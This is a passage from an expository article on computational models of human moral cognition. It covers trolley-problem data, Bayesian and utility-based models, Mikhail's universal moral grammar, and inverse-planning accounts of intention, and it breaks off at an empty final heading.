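# Computational models of human moral cognition

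## What a computational model of moral judgment is

A computational model of moral judgment is an explicit procedure or equation that takes a description of a case and returns a predicted judgment. The description might include who did what, what they knew and who was harmed. The prediction might be the share of people who will call the act acceptable, or how much blame they will assign on a scale from 0 to 100. *How Formal Models Can Illuminate Mechanisms of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* recounts that psychologists had long used such models for perception and simple choices before applying them to morality. Cushman (2023), in *Computational Social Psychology*, still described the models of moral responsibility from the preceding fifteen years as preliminary attempts.

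There are several kinds of moral judgment, and a model has to target one of them. A permissibility judgment is about whether someone may do something. Blame is a graded judgment of a person for what happened, and it depends on cause, intention and foresight. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) reviews an experiment by Cushman in which participants read about Jenny, who welds a piece of metal in a sculpture class. Cushman varied whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed the welding would do so, and whether it did. Ratings of how wrongly she acted depended on her beliefs and desires, and hardly on the outcome. Blame also depended on her beliefs and desires, but it rose when her partner was burned. A model that accurately predicts judgments of wrongness may therefore be poor at predicting blame.

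### What a model adds to a verbal theory

One verbal theory of moral judgment is that people weigh harm against benefit and dislike seeing anyone used. This is compatible with almost any result, because it leaves open how much weight the benefit gets and what counts as using someone. In *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, Kleiman-Weiner makes the same complaint about psychological accounts of cooperation, which without quantitative precision permit many readings and often yield no definite prediction. A modeller has to list the inputs and write down the procedure, so that anyone who follows it gets the same answer and can find out if that answer is wrong.

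The rule "don't cut in line" is a very small model of moral judgment. If people judged by that rule alone, nearly everyone would reject every request to cut. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* (2022), participants' approval came in degrees and varied with the scenario. An amended rule, which allows cutting by anyone who is not asking for the main service, fits no better because it predicts near-total approval in some scenarios and near-total refusal in the rest, while the data show many intermediate levels of approval.

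Cushman points out that minds are so much more complicated than psychologists' models of them that few people take the exact numbers seriously. He thinks formal models are valuable because they are clear. Readers told that cooperation is "intuitive" may interpret both words differently, whereas defining cooperation as a certain strategy in a certain game leaves less to argue about. Formal models can also be combined, so that the output of a model of how people infer someone's goal becomes an input to a model of how they evaluate what that person did. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) advise researchers to look for the effect in the plain data before modelling it, because modelling rarely teaches much when nothing shows up there.

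### The switch and footbridge cases

Much of the field developed around one such effect, which comes from the trolley problem, a set of thought experiments that the philosopher Philippa Foot began and Judith Jarvis Thomson named. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man to his death in front of the trolley, where his body will stop it.

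In both cases one death would save five people, but people judge the cases differently. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in every country, but the level of acceptance varied considerably. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* interprets the evidence the same way. The visitors were volunteers, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men, so the order is more reliable than the percentages.

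In the switch case, the one death is a side effect of saving the five. In the footbridge case, it is the means of saving them, and the bystander must also use personal force on the victim. Nobody can tell from these two cases alone which difference matters, or whether both do.

### Consequences, duties and agreement

Modellers borrow their main ideas from three families of moral philosophy and use them to describe how people make moral judgments. A psychologist who finds that people reason like utilitarians has not shown that utilitarians are right.

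*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) defines consequentialism as evaluating actions by their outcomes. In utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, the right action is the one that produces the largest sum of everyone's welfare. If only lives count, that means making the sacrifice in both trolley cases.

Deontology evaluates the actions themselves, usually through rules and duties. A flat ban on killing forbids both sacrifices. A subtler rule, which forbids killing as a means but sometimes allows a death as a side effect, separates the two cases as most people do. Moral grammar, the theory that people unconsciously parse actions much as they parse sentences, uses rules of this kind.

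Contractualism, in the broad sense that modellers use, holds that an act is permissible if the people it affects would agree to it. The agreement may be a bargain between parties who each look after themselves. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues show how this differs from maximising welfare. Two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving everything to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first would never accept that. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in bargaining theory, picks the division with the largest product of the two gains. Here that is five tokens each, which gives a product of 50 ($5 times $10) but a total of only $15. Levine and colleagues suspect that most people would also find this split fairer. Psychologists long neglected agreement in favour of the other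 two families, but it now has models of its own, including virtual bargaining, in which people imagine what the parties would settle on. Universalization, which judges an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, is closely related.

### The problem and the procedure

Two researchers can accept the same equation and still disagree about what they are claiming with it. David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, separated three levels at which one can explain a mind. At the computational level a researcher defines the problem and its ideal solution; for vision, the problem is to recover a three-dimensional scene from a flat image on the retina. The algorithmic level concerns the steps that the mind really goes through, and the implementation level concerns the nerve cells that carry them out. (The "computational" of Marr's top level is narrower than the one in "computational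 model". A computational model can describe any of the three.)

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) stresses that many different algorithms can solve the same problem. Cushman illustrates this with chess. A player can estimate the value of a move by planning, which means working through the possible replies and the replies to those, or by keeping a tally of how often that move has won in the past. The tally is less accurate but much faster to use when choosing a move. In the footbridge case, planning shows that pushing the man saves five people, while a tally of past experience gives the push a low value because harming people usually turns out badly. Crockett notes that planning closely resembles consequentialism and the learned tally closely resembles deontology. If that is right, a person who seems torn between moral principles may instead be getting conflicting answers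 from two methods of evaluating the same action.

Several disputes about moral models depend on Marr's distinction. A common objection is that nobody does probability theory in their head while judging a neighbour, and the exact calculations do, with few exceptions, require far more computation than people can do. This objection is serious if the model is meant to describe mental steps. Someone working at the computational level can fairly answer that the equation gives the ideal solution and that people approximate it with shortcuts, but then a good match with people's verdicts is no evidence about how they reached them. Modellers differ in how much they want to claim. Wilson and Collins treat models as hypotheses about the algorithm that generates behaviour, while Cushman places most Bayesian models at the computational level.

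Resource rationality, the idea of making the best use of limited time, information and computing power, lies between the two positions. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) applies it to the ethical theories themselves, treating them as efficient strategies for different conditions. A finite mind can consider many affected parties or trace the consequences a long way, but it cannot fully do both. On this account, two people with the same values can therefore disagree simply because one considers more of the affected parties while the other traces the consequences further.

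### Bayes' rule, utility and the logistic function

Most of the models combine a few standard tools. Bayes' rule covers inference, the step from what a person observes to what they believe about things they cannot observe. For a hypothesis *h* and data *d*,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | hⱼ) × P(hⱼ)

Here P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data came in, and P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses under consideration and makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. In Cushman's example, a wet thwack from the kitchen could be an egg, a loaf of bread or a water balloon. Suppose the priors are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, since water balloons are rare in kitchens. Suppose also that the likelihoods are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.8, since bread lands quietly. Multiplying each prior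 by its likelihood gives 0.40, 0.045 and 0.04. Dividing these by their sum gives probabilities of about 82% for the egg, 9% for the bread and 8% for the balloon.

The same rule lets an observer infer a goal from an action. This matters for morality because people care a great deal about intentions but can't observe them directly. The rule can also explain some unequal judgments without assuming bias. Someone who forgives a friend for a rude remark but condemns a stranger for the same remark may be playing favourites, or may have a different prior for the friend, based on years of evidence that the friend is polite.

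Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. Because actions have uncertain results, the expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If each death in the switch case counts as −1, doing nothing has a utility of −5. Diverting the trolley with a switch that always works has a utility of −1, which is better by 4. If the switch jams one time in ten, the expected utility of diverting is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) = −1.4.

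People are not unanimous, though, and the logistic function turns a difference in utility, ΔU, into a probability of saying "acceptable":

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × ΔU))

When the difference is zero, the probability is one half. It rises towards 1 as acting looks better and falls towards 0 as acting looks worse. The parameter β controls how steeply it changes. At β = 0, the probability is always one half, and when β is very large, even a tiny advantage makes the better option almost certain to be chosen. The version for more than two options is called softmax.

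The trolley cases can test the model. With β at 0.36 and ΔU at 4, the formula gives 81% for the switch, which is the figure Awad and colleagues found. It also gives 81% for the footbridge, because the death count is the same, but the observed figure there was 51%. A model that counts only deaths therefore can't account for both cases. Subtracting a penalty of 3.9 from the utility of pushing lowers the footbridge prediction to 51%. In this toy model, the aversion to pushing the man weighs almost as much as four deaths.

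Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe a real model of this form. Participants chose between smaller and larger sums of money for themselves, where the larger sum came with extra electric shocks, either for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. The value of the more harmful option is

V = (1 − κ) × Δm − κ × Δs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs the number of extra shocks, and κ a person's aversion to harm. A logistic function then converts V into the probability of choosing that option. On average κ was higher for shocks to the stranger than for shocks to oneself: people wanted more money to hurt someone else than to be hurt. Blame moved with the same quantities. When participants judged other people's choices, extra shocks raised blame and extra profit lowered it. The parameter has its limits as an explanation, because κ is only an exchange rate between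 money and pain. It would come out high if people found a stranger's pain especially bad, and equally if ill-gotten money lost its appeal. Crockett and her co-workers needed brain scans to separate the two, and the scans favoured the second explanation.

### How researchers measure fit

The most common measure is the correlation between a model's predictions and people's average judgments over a set of cases. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions and judgments fall on a rising straight line when plotted against each other. Correlation ignores the overall level of the predictions, so a model can score 1 even if its predictions are twenty points too low in every case.

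A close fit can also come too cheaply. The repaired trolley model matches both percentages exactly, but it has two adjustable numbers, β and the penalty, for two data points, and it would have matched almost any other pair just as well. Researchers therefore charge a model for its parameters. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which *Computational modeling of choice-induced preference change* states in its usual form, is

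AIC = −2LL + 2k

where k is the number of free parameters and LL the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the observed answers are if the model is true. Lower is better. Suppose a third parameter raises the log-likelihood from −100 to −99.5. The AIC goes from 204 to 205, and the simpler model wins. A stricter relative, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), replaces the 2 in front of k with the natural logarithm of the number of observations.

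To find out which predictors matter in a model, researchers remove one at a time, refit the model and measure how much worse it fits. Without its penalty, the trolley model predicts the same judgment for both cases. The method is misleading when two predictors always occur together, as killing as a means and personal force do in these cases. Both look unnecessary because removing either one leaves the other to supply the same information.

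All of these comparisons depend on how good the rival models are. Wilson and Collins insist that rival models must not be strawmen and that modellers should put as much effort into fitting them as into fitting their favourite. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) goes further, using a purely predictive, data-driven model to criticise a simple model of choices about whom a self-driving car should spare.

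### Averages and individuals

Each visitor to the trolley website answered the footbridge case once, and 51% chose the sacrifice. Everyone may have been torn, or about half may have been certain that the sacrifice was right and the rest certain that it was wrong. The logistic model fits both situations equally well, though they are psychologically very different. Kleiman-Weiner suggests that a single person's judgments may be graded because the person is unsure what the agent intended. That could be true, but a graded average is weak evidence for it, since disagreement between people produces the same curve.

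Laws in psychology usually concern individuals, but the tests often use pooled data. Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch (2024), in *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models*, trace the debate over this back to the 1950s. An average can even have a property that no individual has. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* cites Condorcet's paradox, which needs only three voters. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, yet a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A.

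In research on fast decisions, according to *Small is beautiful*, models fitted to pooled data often agree well with models fitted to each person, though checking the individuals is still advisable. *Competing fairness ideals underlie wealth inequality across decision contexts* reports such a check, giving AIC and BIC separately for each participant. Sixteen participants kept their $1 in every round of one of the games, which a group average would have hidden.

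## Trolley problems and Mikhail's moral grammar

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls compared people's sense of justice with their sense of grammar. English speakers can tell that "the dog chased the cat" is a sentence and "dog the cat chased the" is not. They can do this with sentences they have never heard, though few could write down the rules. Rawls suspected that moral judgment is similar, and that a correct account of it would need principles well beyond everyday maxims.

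Mikhail took the comparison between morality and grammar from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued that children can learn to speak quickly from patchy evidence because they are born with a universal grammar. This grammar is a set of principles common to all human languages, with some settings, called parameters, that each child fixes from the speech around it. Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998) presented the moral version of the idea to cognitive scientists in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*. In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) argued that all humans have a moral faculty, which produces judgments from the causes and consequences of actions.

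Chomsky also separated competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion when tired, distracted or halfway through a long sentence. Rawls made a similar distinction in saying that a theory of justice should fit people's considered judgments, the ones they make in good conditions and without considering their own interests. Mahlmann (2023), in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, complains that recent studies in moral psychology sometimes overlook this distinction. It matters below because defenders of moral grammar can attribute an answer that doesn't fit their theory to performance.

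### From a story to an act tree

John Mikhail, who trained in philosophy and law, turned the analogy into a model. He outlined it in a 2007 article, *Universal moral grammar*, and worked it out in full in his 2011 book, *Elements of Moral Cognition*. Mikhail (2007) proposes that people are intuitive lawyers who, without noticing, describe an action in terms a court would recognise and then apply rules to that description. He places the theory at the top of Marr's three levels, the one that concerns the problem to be solved.

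In one version of the switch case, a passenger called Denise can divert the train. The story never mentions means, side effects or battery (the legal term for unlawful physical contact). Readers have to infer these, and Mikhail breaks that inference into steps.

1. *Temporal structure.* The reader puts the events in order: Denise throws the switch, the train turns, the train hits the man.
2. *Causal structure.* The reader works out what causes or prevents what. "Kill" becomes "cause to die", and turning the train both prevents five deaths and causes one.
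3. *Moral structure.* The reader marks the effects as good or bad. A death is bad, so preventing one is good.
4. *Intentional structure.* Unless the story suggests otherwise, the reader presumes that the agent is pursuing the good effects and not the bad ones. Together with the causal order, this determines the agent's goal, the means to it and the side effects.
5. *Deontic structure.* The reader identifies any acts of battery or homicide, finds their place among the means, ends and side effects, and applies the rules about what is forbidden or permitted.

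The result of the first four steps, with batteries and homicides marked on it, is a structural description, which Mikhail draws as an act tree. The agent's bodily action is at the bottom of the trunk, the goal is at the top, and the means are in between. Side effects are branches. The English word "by" helps show where an event belongs. Denise saves the five *by* turning the train, which she does *by* throwing the switch. She doesn't save the five by killing the man, so his death goes on a branch.

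### The rules and the verdicts they give

The ban on intentional battery forbids knowingly or purposely causing harmful contact with someone who has not consented to it, which includes hitting a person with a train. A second ban covers homicide. The rescue principle, by contrast, requires people to prevent deaths when they have an acceptable way of doing so.

The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, governs the exceptions to the bans. It allows an otherwise forbidden act on four conditions: the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one as either a goal or a means, the good outweighs the bad, and no better option is available. Anything the rules do not forbid is permissible.

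The trunk of Denise's act tree runs from throwing the switch, through turning the train, to saving the five. The train's contact with the man and his death are on a branch. She knows that both will happen, so both bans apply at first sight. But the act is permissible because throwing a switch is not wrong in itself, the harm is not part of her plan, five lives outweigh one, and she has no better option.

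In the footbridge case, Frank's trunk runs from shoving a heavy man, through the man's body hitting the train and stopping it, to saving the five. The shove and the collision are both batteries, and Frank needs both to save the five. Double effect cannot excuse harm on the trunk, and the rescue principle does not help because it requires an acceptable means. The man's death is on a branch, because Frank needs only a body in front of the train and his plan would still have worked if the man had somehow survived. Under Mikhail's model, the act is therefore impermissible because Frank uses battery as a means, even if he did not intend to kill.

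Besides using personal force, Frank puts the man in a new danger, whereas Denise redirects an existing one. Loop-track cases remove both differences and so isolate double effect. Ned, like Denise, can throw a switch, but his side track loops back to the main line ahead of the five. A man on the loop is heavy enough to slow the train, giving the five time to escape. Ned's trunk runs from throwing the switch, through turning the train, through the train hitting the man, to saving the five. Without the collision the train would come round and kill them, so the battery is a means and the act is impermissible. Oscar faces the same layout, except that a heavy object behind the man will slow the train. His plan would work just as well if the man were not there, so the collision with the man moves to a branch and the act is permissible.

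### How the verdicts compare with people's judgments

In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman, Mikhail and colleagues (2007) put these four cases to about 5,000 visitors to a Harvard website. They compared only each person's first answer, to keep one case from influencing the next.

| Case | Where the contact with the man belongs | Model's verdict | Participants who judged the act permissible |
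|---|---|---|---|
| Denise (switch) | branch | permissible | 89% |
| Frank (footbridge) | trunk | impermissible | 11% |
| Ned (loop, heavy man) | trunk | impermissible | 56% |
| Oscar (loop, heavy object) | branch | permissible | 72% |

As predicted, both cases with the battery on a branch got more approval than both cases with it on the trunk. The Ned and Oscar cases differ almost only in where the battery is in the tree, so the 16-point gap between them is good evidence that people are sensitive to its position.

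Ned is nevertheless a problem for the model, because most participants permitted what it forbids. Thomson, who devised the original loop case, thought that an extra stretch of track could hardly make turning the trolley wrong, and the majority evidently agreed. The 78-point gap between Denise and Frank is also a problem. If the differences between the two cases add up, the place of the battery accounts for about a fifth of the gap, and the rest must come from something else, such as personal contact or the creation of a new threat. Frank's tree contains an extra battery, the shove, but the rules as Mikhail states them give no reason why a second battery should matter once the first has made the act impermissible.

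The gap in approval between Denise's and Frank's acts appeared in all 36 subgroups large enough to test, defined by traits such as country, religion, education and age. Frank's act had the approval of 11% of people who had read moral philosophy and 11% of those who had not. (The paper's table lists 90% for men and for Muslims in Frank's case, but these are almost certainly misprints.) The case for universality is much weaker than the list of subgroups suggests, because 2,218 of the 2,646 people in this comparison were from the United States. Approval of the footbridge sacrifice was also far below the 51% that Awad and colleagues later found with a different sample and survey. Moral grammar can explain how the cases rank, but not why approval levels differ so much between studies.

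### Consistent judgments without a stated principle

If people consciously reasoned from double effect, they should be able to cite it. Hauser and colleagues asked participants who had permitted Denise's act and rejected Frank's to explain the difference. They used a very lenient standard, accepting any true factual difference between the stories that the participant offered as the reason. Of 330 usable explanations, 30% met this standard. The figure was 41% among participants who had read moral philosophy and 27% among the rest. Other participants wrote that it was a gut feeling, or justified one verdict by the number of lives saved and the other by saying that killing is wrong, without noticing the conflict.

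The stories of Ned and Oscar provided a sharper but smaller test. Only 5.8% of people who saw both in a single session judged them differently, presumably because the stories are so alike. The researchers therefore wrote to people who had seen only one story, and 207 of them judged the other about 20 weeks later. A third of these people judged Oscar's act permissible and Ned's impermissible. Of the 23 usable explanations, three were sufficient to justify the different judgments.

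The researchers discarded 267 of the 597 answers in the first comparison. Some were blank, while others added an assumption, for instance that a man's body could not stop a train. Someone who believed that while reading had a good reason to reject Frank's plan without relying on hidden principles. The researchers think people more often made such assumptions to explain a judgment they had already reached. If the researchers are wrong, the gap between judgments and stated principles is smaller than it seems.

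People can state some moral principles more easily than others. Hauser, Young and Cushman's *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy* (2011) describes an experiment with about 300 people and 18 pairs of dilemmas. It tested three principles: that harm by action is worse than harm by omission, that harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it, and that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect. Judgments followed the principles in 17 of the pairs. When participants explained their judgments, 80% identified the difference between action and omission and 60% identified physical contact, but only 30% identified the difference between means and side effects. So the analogy with grammar fits the principle about means and side effects (double effect) fairly well, but fits the one about omissions badly.

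### Testing the trees directly

Verdicts are indirect evidence for act trees, because other procedures might produce the same verdicts. In *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018) used linguistic probes to find out how people break an action down. They drew trees for two classic dilemmas and used them to predict people's answers. Most answers supported the trees, and three of the six studies were devoted to explaining those that did not. They applied the method to a less familiar case in the fifth study, and used the sixth to argue that it captures people's representations better than an alternative approach does.

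These studies support the claim that people can sort an action into means, ends and side effects. They leave open whether people do this before they judge, and whether it causes their judgments. The philosopher Ron Mallon challenged the whole programme with a version of this question. In *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, he calls the research worthwhile even if the analogy turns out to be weak, but he distinguishes principles that fit people's judgments from principles that are actually in their heads. Hauser and colleagues accept the distinction and are looking for principles of the second kind. They concede that they cannot yet say whether the ones they tested belong to a moral faculty or to the more general systems that feed into it.

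The psychologist Joshua Greene and his co-workers offer a rival explanation, that emotional responses produce the refusals. They scanned the brains of people considering "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge, and found activity in regions that process emotion. Mikhail replies in *Any Animal Whatever* that 22 of the 25 personal scenarios describe battery, murder or both, two more describe rape and sexual battery, and the last describes a negligent failure to rescue. The scans therefore cannot separate an emotional reaction from the recognition of a serious crime. Evidence from brain damage is harder for Mikhail to accommodate. Six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that links emotion to decisions, approved of pushing the man and similar acts more often than other people did, but judged impersonal dilemmas normally. If a verdict depended only on the act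 tree, damage to emotion should not have changed it unless the damage had also changed the tree. Hauser and colleagues, who report these results, suggest something similar, that emotion may influence how people represent an action.

### The argument from endlessly many new cases

Mikhail gives two main arguments for moral grammar. The first starts from people's ability to judge an unlimited variety of acts, including ones they have never come across. A finite mind cannot store a verdict for each of them. Small changes to a story also shift the verdicts in predictable ways, so they are not random. Mikhail concludes that people must have a finite set of rules and concepts that generates the verdicts, which he calls a moral grammar.

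Nobody seriously disputes that people can judge new cases, or that they cannot have memorised the answers. The trolley data also support the claim about predictable shifts, at least for groups. The last step is weak because people could judge new cases without rules. They could compare a case with ones they remember, or rely on the learned tally of good and bad experiences that Cushman describes. Either method could handle an unlimited number of cases. Resemblance has trouble explaining judgments about Ned and Oscar, whose stories are so similar that it should give them nearly the same verdict. However, most participants who saw both in one session did give them the same verdict.

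The 16-point gap would not exist unless the mind represented causes and intentions, but these representations need not be specific to morality. People also distinguish means from side effects whenever they follow a recipe or guess why a colleague left early. Hauser and colleagues agree that the systems for representing actions, intentions and outcomes are general. They limit the moral faculty to the step that combines the output of these systems into a verdict, which makes the proposed innate component much smaller.

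### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's best-known argument for innate grammar is that children end up knowing more about their language than the speech they hear could have taught them. The moral version runs as follows:

1. Children come to follow moral principles such as the ban on battery and the doctrine of double effect.
2. The examples, instructions and corrections they receive are too few and too unclear for them to learn these principles.
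3. Whatever people know without having been able to learn it is innate.
4. So the principles, or something from which they develop, are innate.

Mikhail supports the claim about what children know with evidence from developmental psychology. For example, three- and four-year-olds already use an agent's purpose to distinguish two acts with the same result. But this ability falls well short of the principle of double effect, which has four conditions, and a 16-point gap among adults is modest evidence that even they have the principle in that exact form.

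Most critics attack the claim that children get too little evidence to learn moral rules. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate*, grants that people everywhere have moral rules but finds the evidence for innateness unpersuasive. Parents punish, explain, show disappointment and withdraw affection, so children get far more correction in morals than in grammar. The philosopher Kim Sterelny adds that adults organise this learning by stating norms openly and illustrating them with stories, whereas they rarely explain syntax to toddlers.

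Defenders can reasonably reply, at least for double effect, that parents who can't state a principle can't teach it in words, and 70% of adults in the experiment on the three principles did not state this one. But parents can pass on a pattern without stating it. A child who sees them furious about a deliberate shove and forgiving about an accidental one gets information about intention each time. How much a child can learn from such reactions depends on how the child learns, and later researchers have shown that a statistical learner can infer a rule of this kind from a few examples.

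Even if children don't learn the distinction between goals and side effects from moral examples, it need not be innate moral knowledge. Another possibility is that they learn it by watching people act, mostly in situations unrelated to morality, and then use it in moral judgments. *Moral Nativism* (2017) reviews the arguments on both sides and finds little evidence for a moral version of Chomsky's principles and parameters, but takes the ease with which children learn moral rules as a sign that the brain is somehow prepared for them. The evidence supports this intermediate position better than it supports either an innate doctrine of double effect or a blank slate.

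### How far the comparison with language holds

The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected early on to the comparison between morality and language. He argued that a sentence is English if all native speakers agree that it is, but that people can all condemn something that isn't wrong. According to a seminar announcement from the University of Oslo (2024), Mikhail replies that Nagel neglects the distinction between competence and performance. The objection also doesn't apply to a model that only predicts what people will judge permissible.

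Prinz doubts that morality has a critical period, as language does, or that learning a second morality resembles learning a second language. Hauser and colleagues reply that linguists could establish these facts about language only because they already knew in some detail what a mature speaker knows, and that nobody has systematically compared people learning a first and a second moral system. Prinz and Mallon also point out that neither psychopaths nor patients with prefrontal damage have the purely moral deficit one would expect if the brain had a dedicated moral organ. Hauser and colleagues answer that researchers gave these people the wrong tests, which scored their justifications or asked them to tell moral rules from conventions. These replies are fair, but they show only that the analogy is untested, and Hauser and colleagues themselves say that a verdict on it is a long way off.

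Disagreement between people is a more serious difficulty. Speakers of the same dialect agree almost completely about simple sentences, and Chomsky's theory uses parameters to explain differences between languages. If morality worked like this, people would agree within a community and differ between communities. The loop data show nearly the opposite. About half of each religious group judged Ned's act permissible (56% of Catholics, 58% of Protestants and 53% of people with no religion). A parameter that each culture sets for its members can't produce this pattern. Defenders could attribute one half of each group's judgments to performance errors, but they would need a way to tell which half is in error without relying on the model itself.

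In a 2007 critique of universal moral grammar, the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the philosopher Pierre Jacob object that its verdicts are all-or-nothing. In Mikhail's model an act is forbidden, permissible or obligatory, whereas people readily say that one forbidden act is worse than another. Pooled percentages such as Ned's 56% cannot settle whether individual judgments come in degrees. But when Hauser and colleagues state their own principles, they write that harm as a means is morally *worse* than harm as a side effect. Such a principle counts against an act without deciding the verdict, much like the penalty in the toy trolley model. It fits the small gap between Ned and Oscar better than an outright ban does.

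Mikhail's fourth step may also obscure some of the gradation. It presumes good intentions and gives each effect one definite place in the tree, which is reasonable for Denise, whose story contains no hint of malice. Outside the laboratory, observers are often unsure whether a harm was part of the plan, and someone who is 70% sure it was a side effect has no single tree to judge.

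## Judging permissibility by inferring an agent's intention

Inverse planning is one account of how an observer could become 70% sure that a harm was a side effect. A person who plans reasons from goals and beliefs to an action. The observer works back from the action, assuming that the person chose sensibly and asking which goals and beliefs would have made the action a sensible choice.

Suppose a driver cuts across a neighbour's flower bed to reach the road. Beforehand, the observer puts the probability that this driver wants to ruin the flowers at 0.1. A driver who wanted that would take the route with probability 0.9. A driver who didn't would take it with probability 0.3, because it is a little quicker. Bayes' rule gives

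P(wants the harm | crosses the bed) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25

The observer is now more suspicious, but still thinks the driver was probably in a hurry. The result depends heavily on how good the innocent reason is. If the route saved so much time that 90% of harmless drivers would take it, the probability that the driver meant harm would stay at 0.1. If it saved no time and only 1% of them would take it, that probability would rise to 0.91.

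In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed the method into a model that makes numerical predictions, building on their *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). They showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze. In the model, every move carries a penalty until the figure reaches its goal, so a sensible figure takes the shortest route, and a softmax function allows for some bad moves. Participants inferred the goal during the movement in one experiment and afterwards in another, and in a third they predicted what the figure would do next. Baker and his colleagues concluded that people's inferences about goals are approximately rational, at least in mazes. The figure could always see the whole maze, so the experiments did not test inferences about false beliefs.

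Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) extended the method to social goals in *Help or Hinder*. Even infants can tell whether one agent is helping or hindering another agent who is trying to climb a hill or open a box. Pushing someone uphill helps only if they are trying to get up, so the observer has to consider both agents' goals together.

In inverse planning, Mikhail's presumption of good intentions becomes a low prior probability of malice, which evidence can overturn. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone who raises a hand and hits a person who has suddenly stood up from her chair. Observers may judge this more harshly if the gesture was meant to hit her than if it was meant to answer a question.

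### Influence diagrams and the counterfactual test

Knowing what people want is not enough to know what they intend. The philosopher Michael Bratman gives the example of a person who wants a milkshake and also wants to go on a diet. Having both desires is normal, but nobody can coherently intend to do both. An intention is a plan the person has settled on, and it covers only some of the plan's foreseeable effects.

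*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) represents a plan with an influence diagram, a network of boxes joined by arrows. The boxes stand for the agent's choices, states of the world, and utilities, which measure how much the agent values those states. In the switch case, an arrow runs from the choice to throw the switch to the track the trolley takes. From there, one chain of arrows runs through whether the trolley hits the five and whether they die, and ends in a utility of 5 for their survival. A parallel chain runs through the same steps for the one man and ends in a utility of −1 for his death. Throwing the switch also has a small negative utility because it departs from the default of doing nothing. A rational agent picks the choice with the highest expected utility, which here is to throw the switch.

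The modeller separates intended outcomes from side effects by removing part of the diagram and solving it again. The agent would still throw the switch if the chain for the one man were removed, so his death is a side effect. Removing the chain for the five would leave the agent no reason to throw it, so their survival is intended. In general, the intention is the smallest set of outcomes whose removal changes the agent's choice.

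The loop case has a different diagram, because the five survive only if the trolley hits the man. Throwing the switch would achieve nothing if the trolley missed him, so the agent intends the collision. The agent does not intend his death, because the plan would work just as well if he survived being hit. The footbridge case has the same structure, with a push in place of the switch. So far the test gives the same results as Mikhail's act trees.

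It can also handle plans with several steps. Suppose one person is on the main track, five are on a side track, and a second switch can send the trolley from the side track onto an empty one. Someone who throws the first switch directs the trolley at five people to save one. This looks terrible until the observer, who has to judge the whole plan, infers that the person also intends to throw the second switch.

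### From intention to permissibility

The 2015 model calculates permissibility as a weighted average:

permissibility = 0.8 × intention term + 0.2 × welfare term

intention term = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (0.3 − p)))

welfare term = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × L))

Here p is the probability that the agent intended to harm someone, and L is the number of lives saved minus the number lost. Both terms use the logistic function, so they lie between 0 and 1.

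Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not model the footbridge case, and for the loop case they predicted only that people would find it less permissible than the switch case. But the equations can be applied to all three. Suppose that observers give a 0.1 probability to malice in the switch case, and that hitting a person with a trolley counts as harm, so that p is 1 in the other two cases. The table compares the results with the judgments that Hauser and colleagues collected.

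| Case | p | Intention term | Welfare term | Predicted approval | Observed approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 80% | 89% |
| Loop, heavy man | 1 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 16% | 56% |
| Footbridge | 1 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 16% | 11% |

The weights come from an experiment with different cases, so the exact percentages don't matter much. A more serious problem is that the equations, like Mikhail's rules, don't distinguish the loop case from the footbridge case, whatever the weights.

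The equations also leave out the victim's mental states. In *Mental states*, Kupfer et al. (2026) note that moral judgments depend on the victim's consent, capacity for suffering and perceived deservingness, as well as on what the agent was thinking. If the heavy man had volunteered to be pushed, his body would still be the means of stopping the trolley. Mikhail's definition of battery would exclude this push because it requires a lack of consent.

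### The brother experiment

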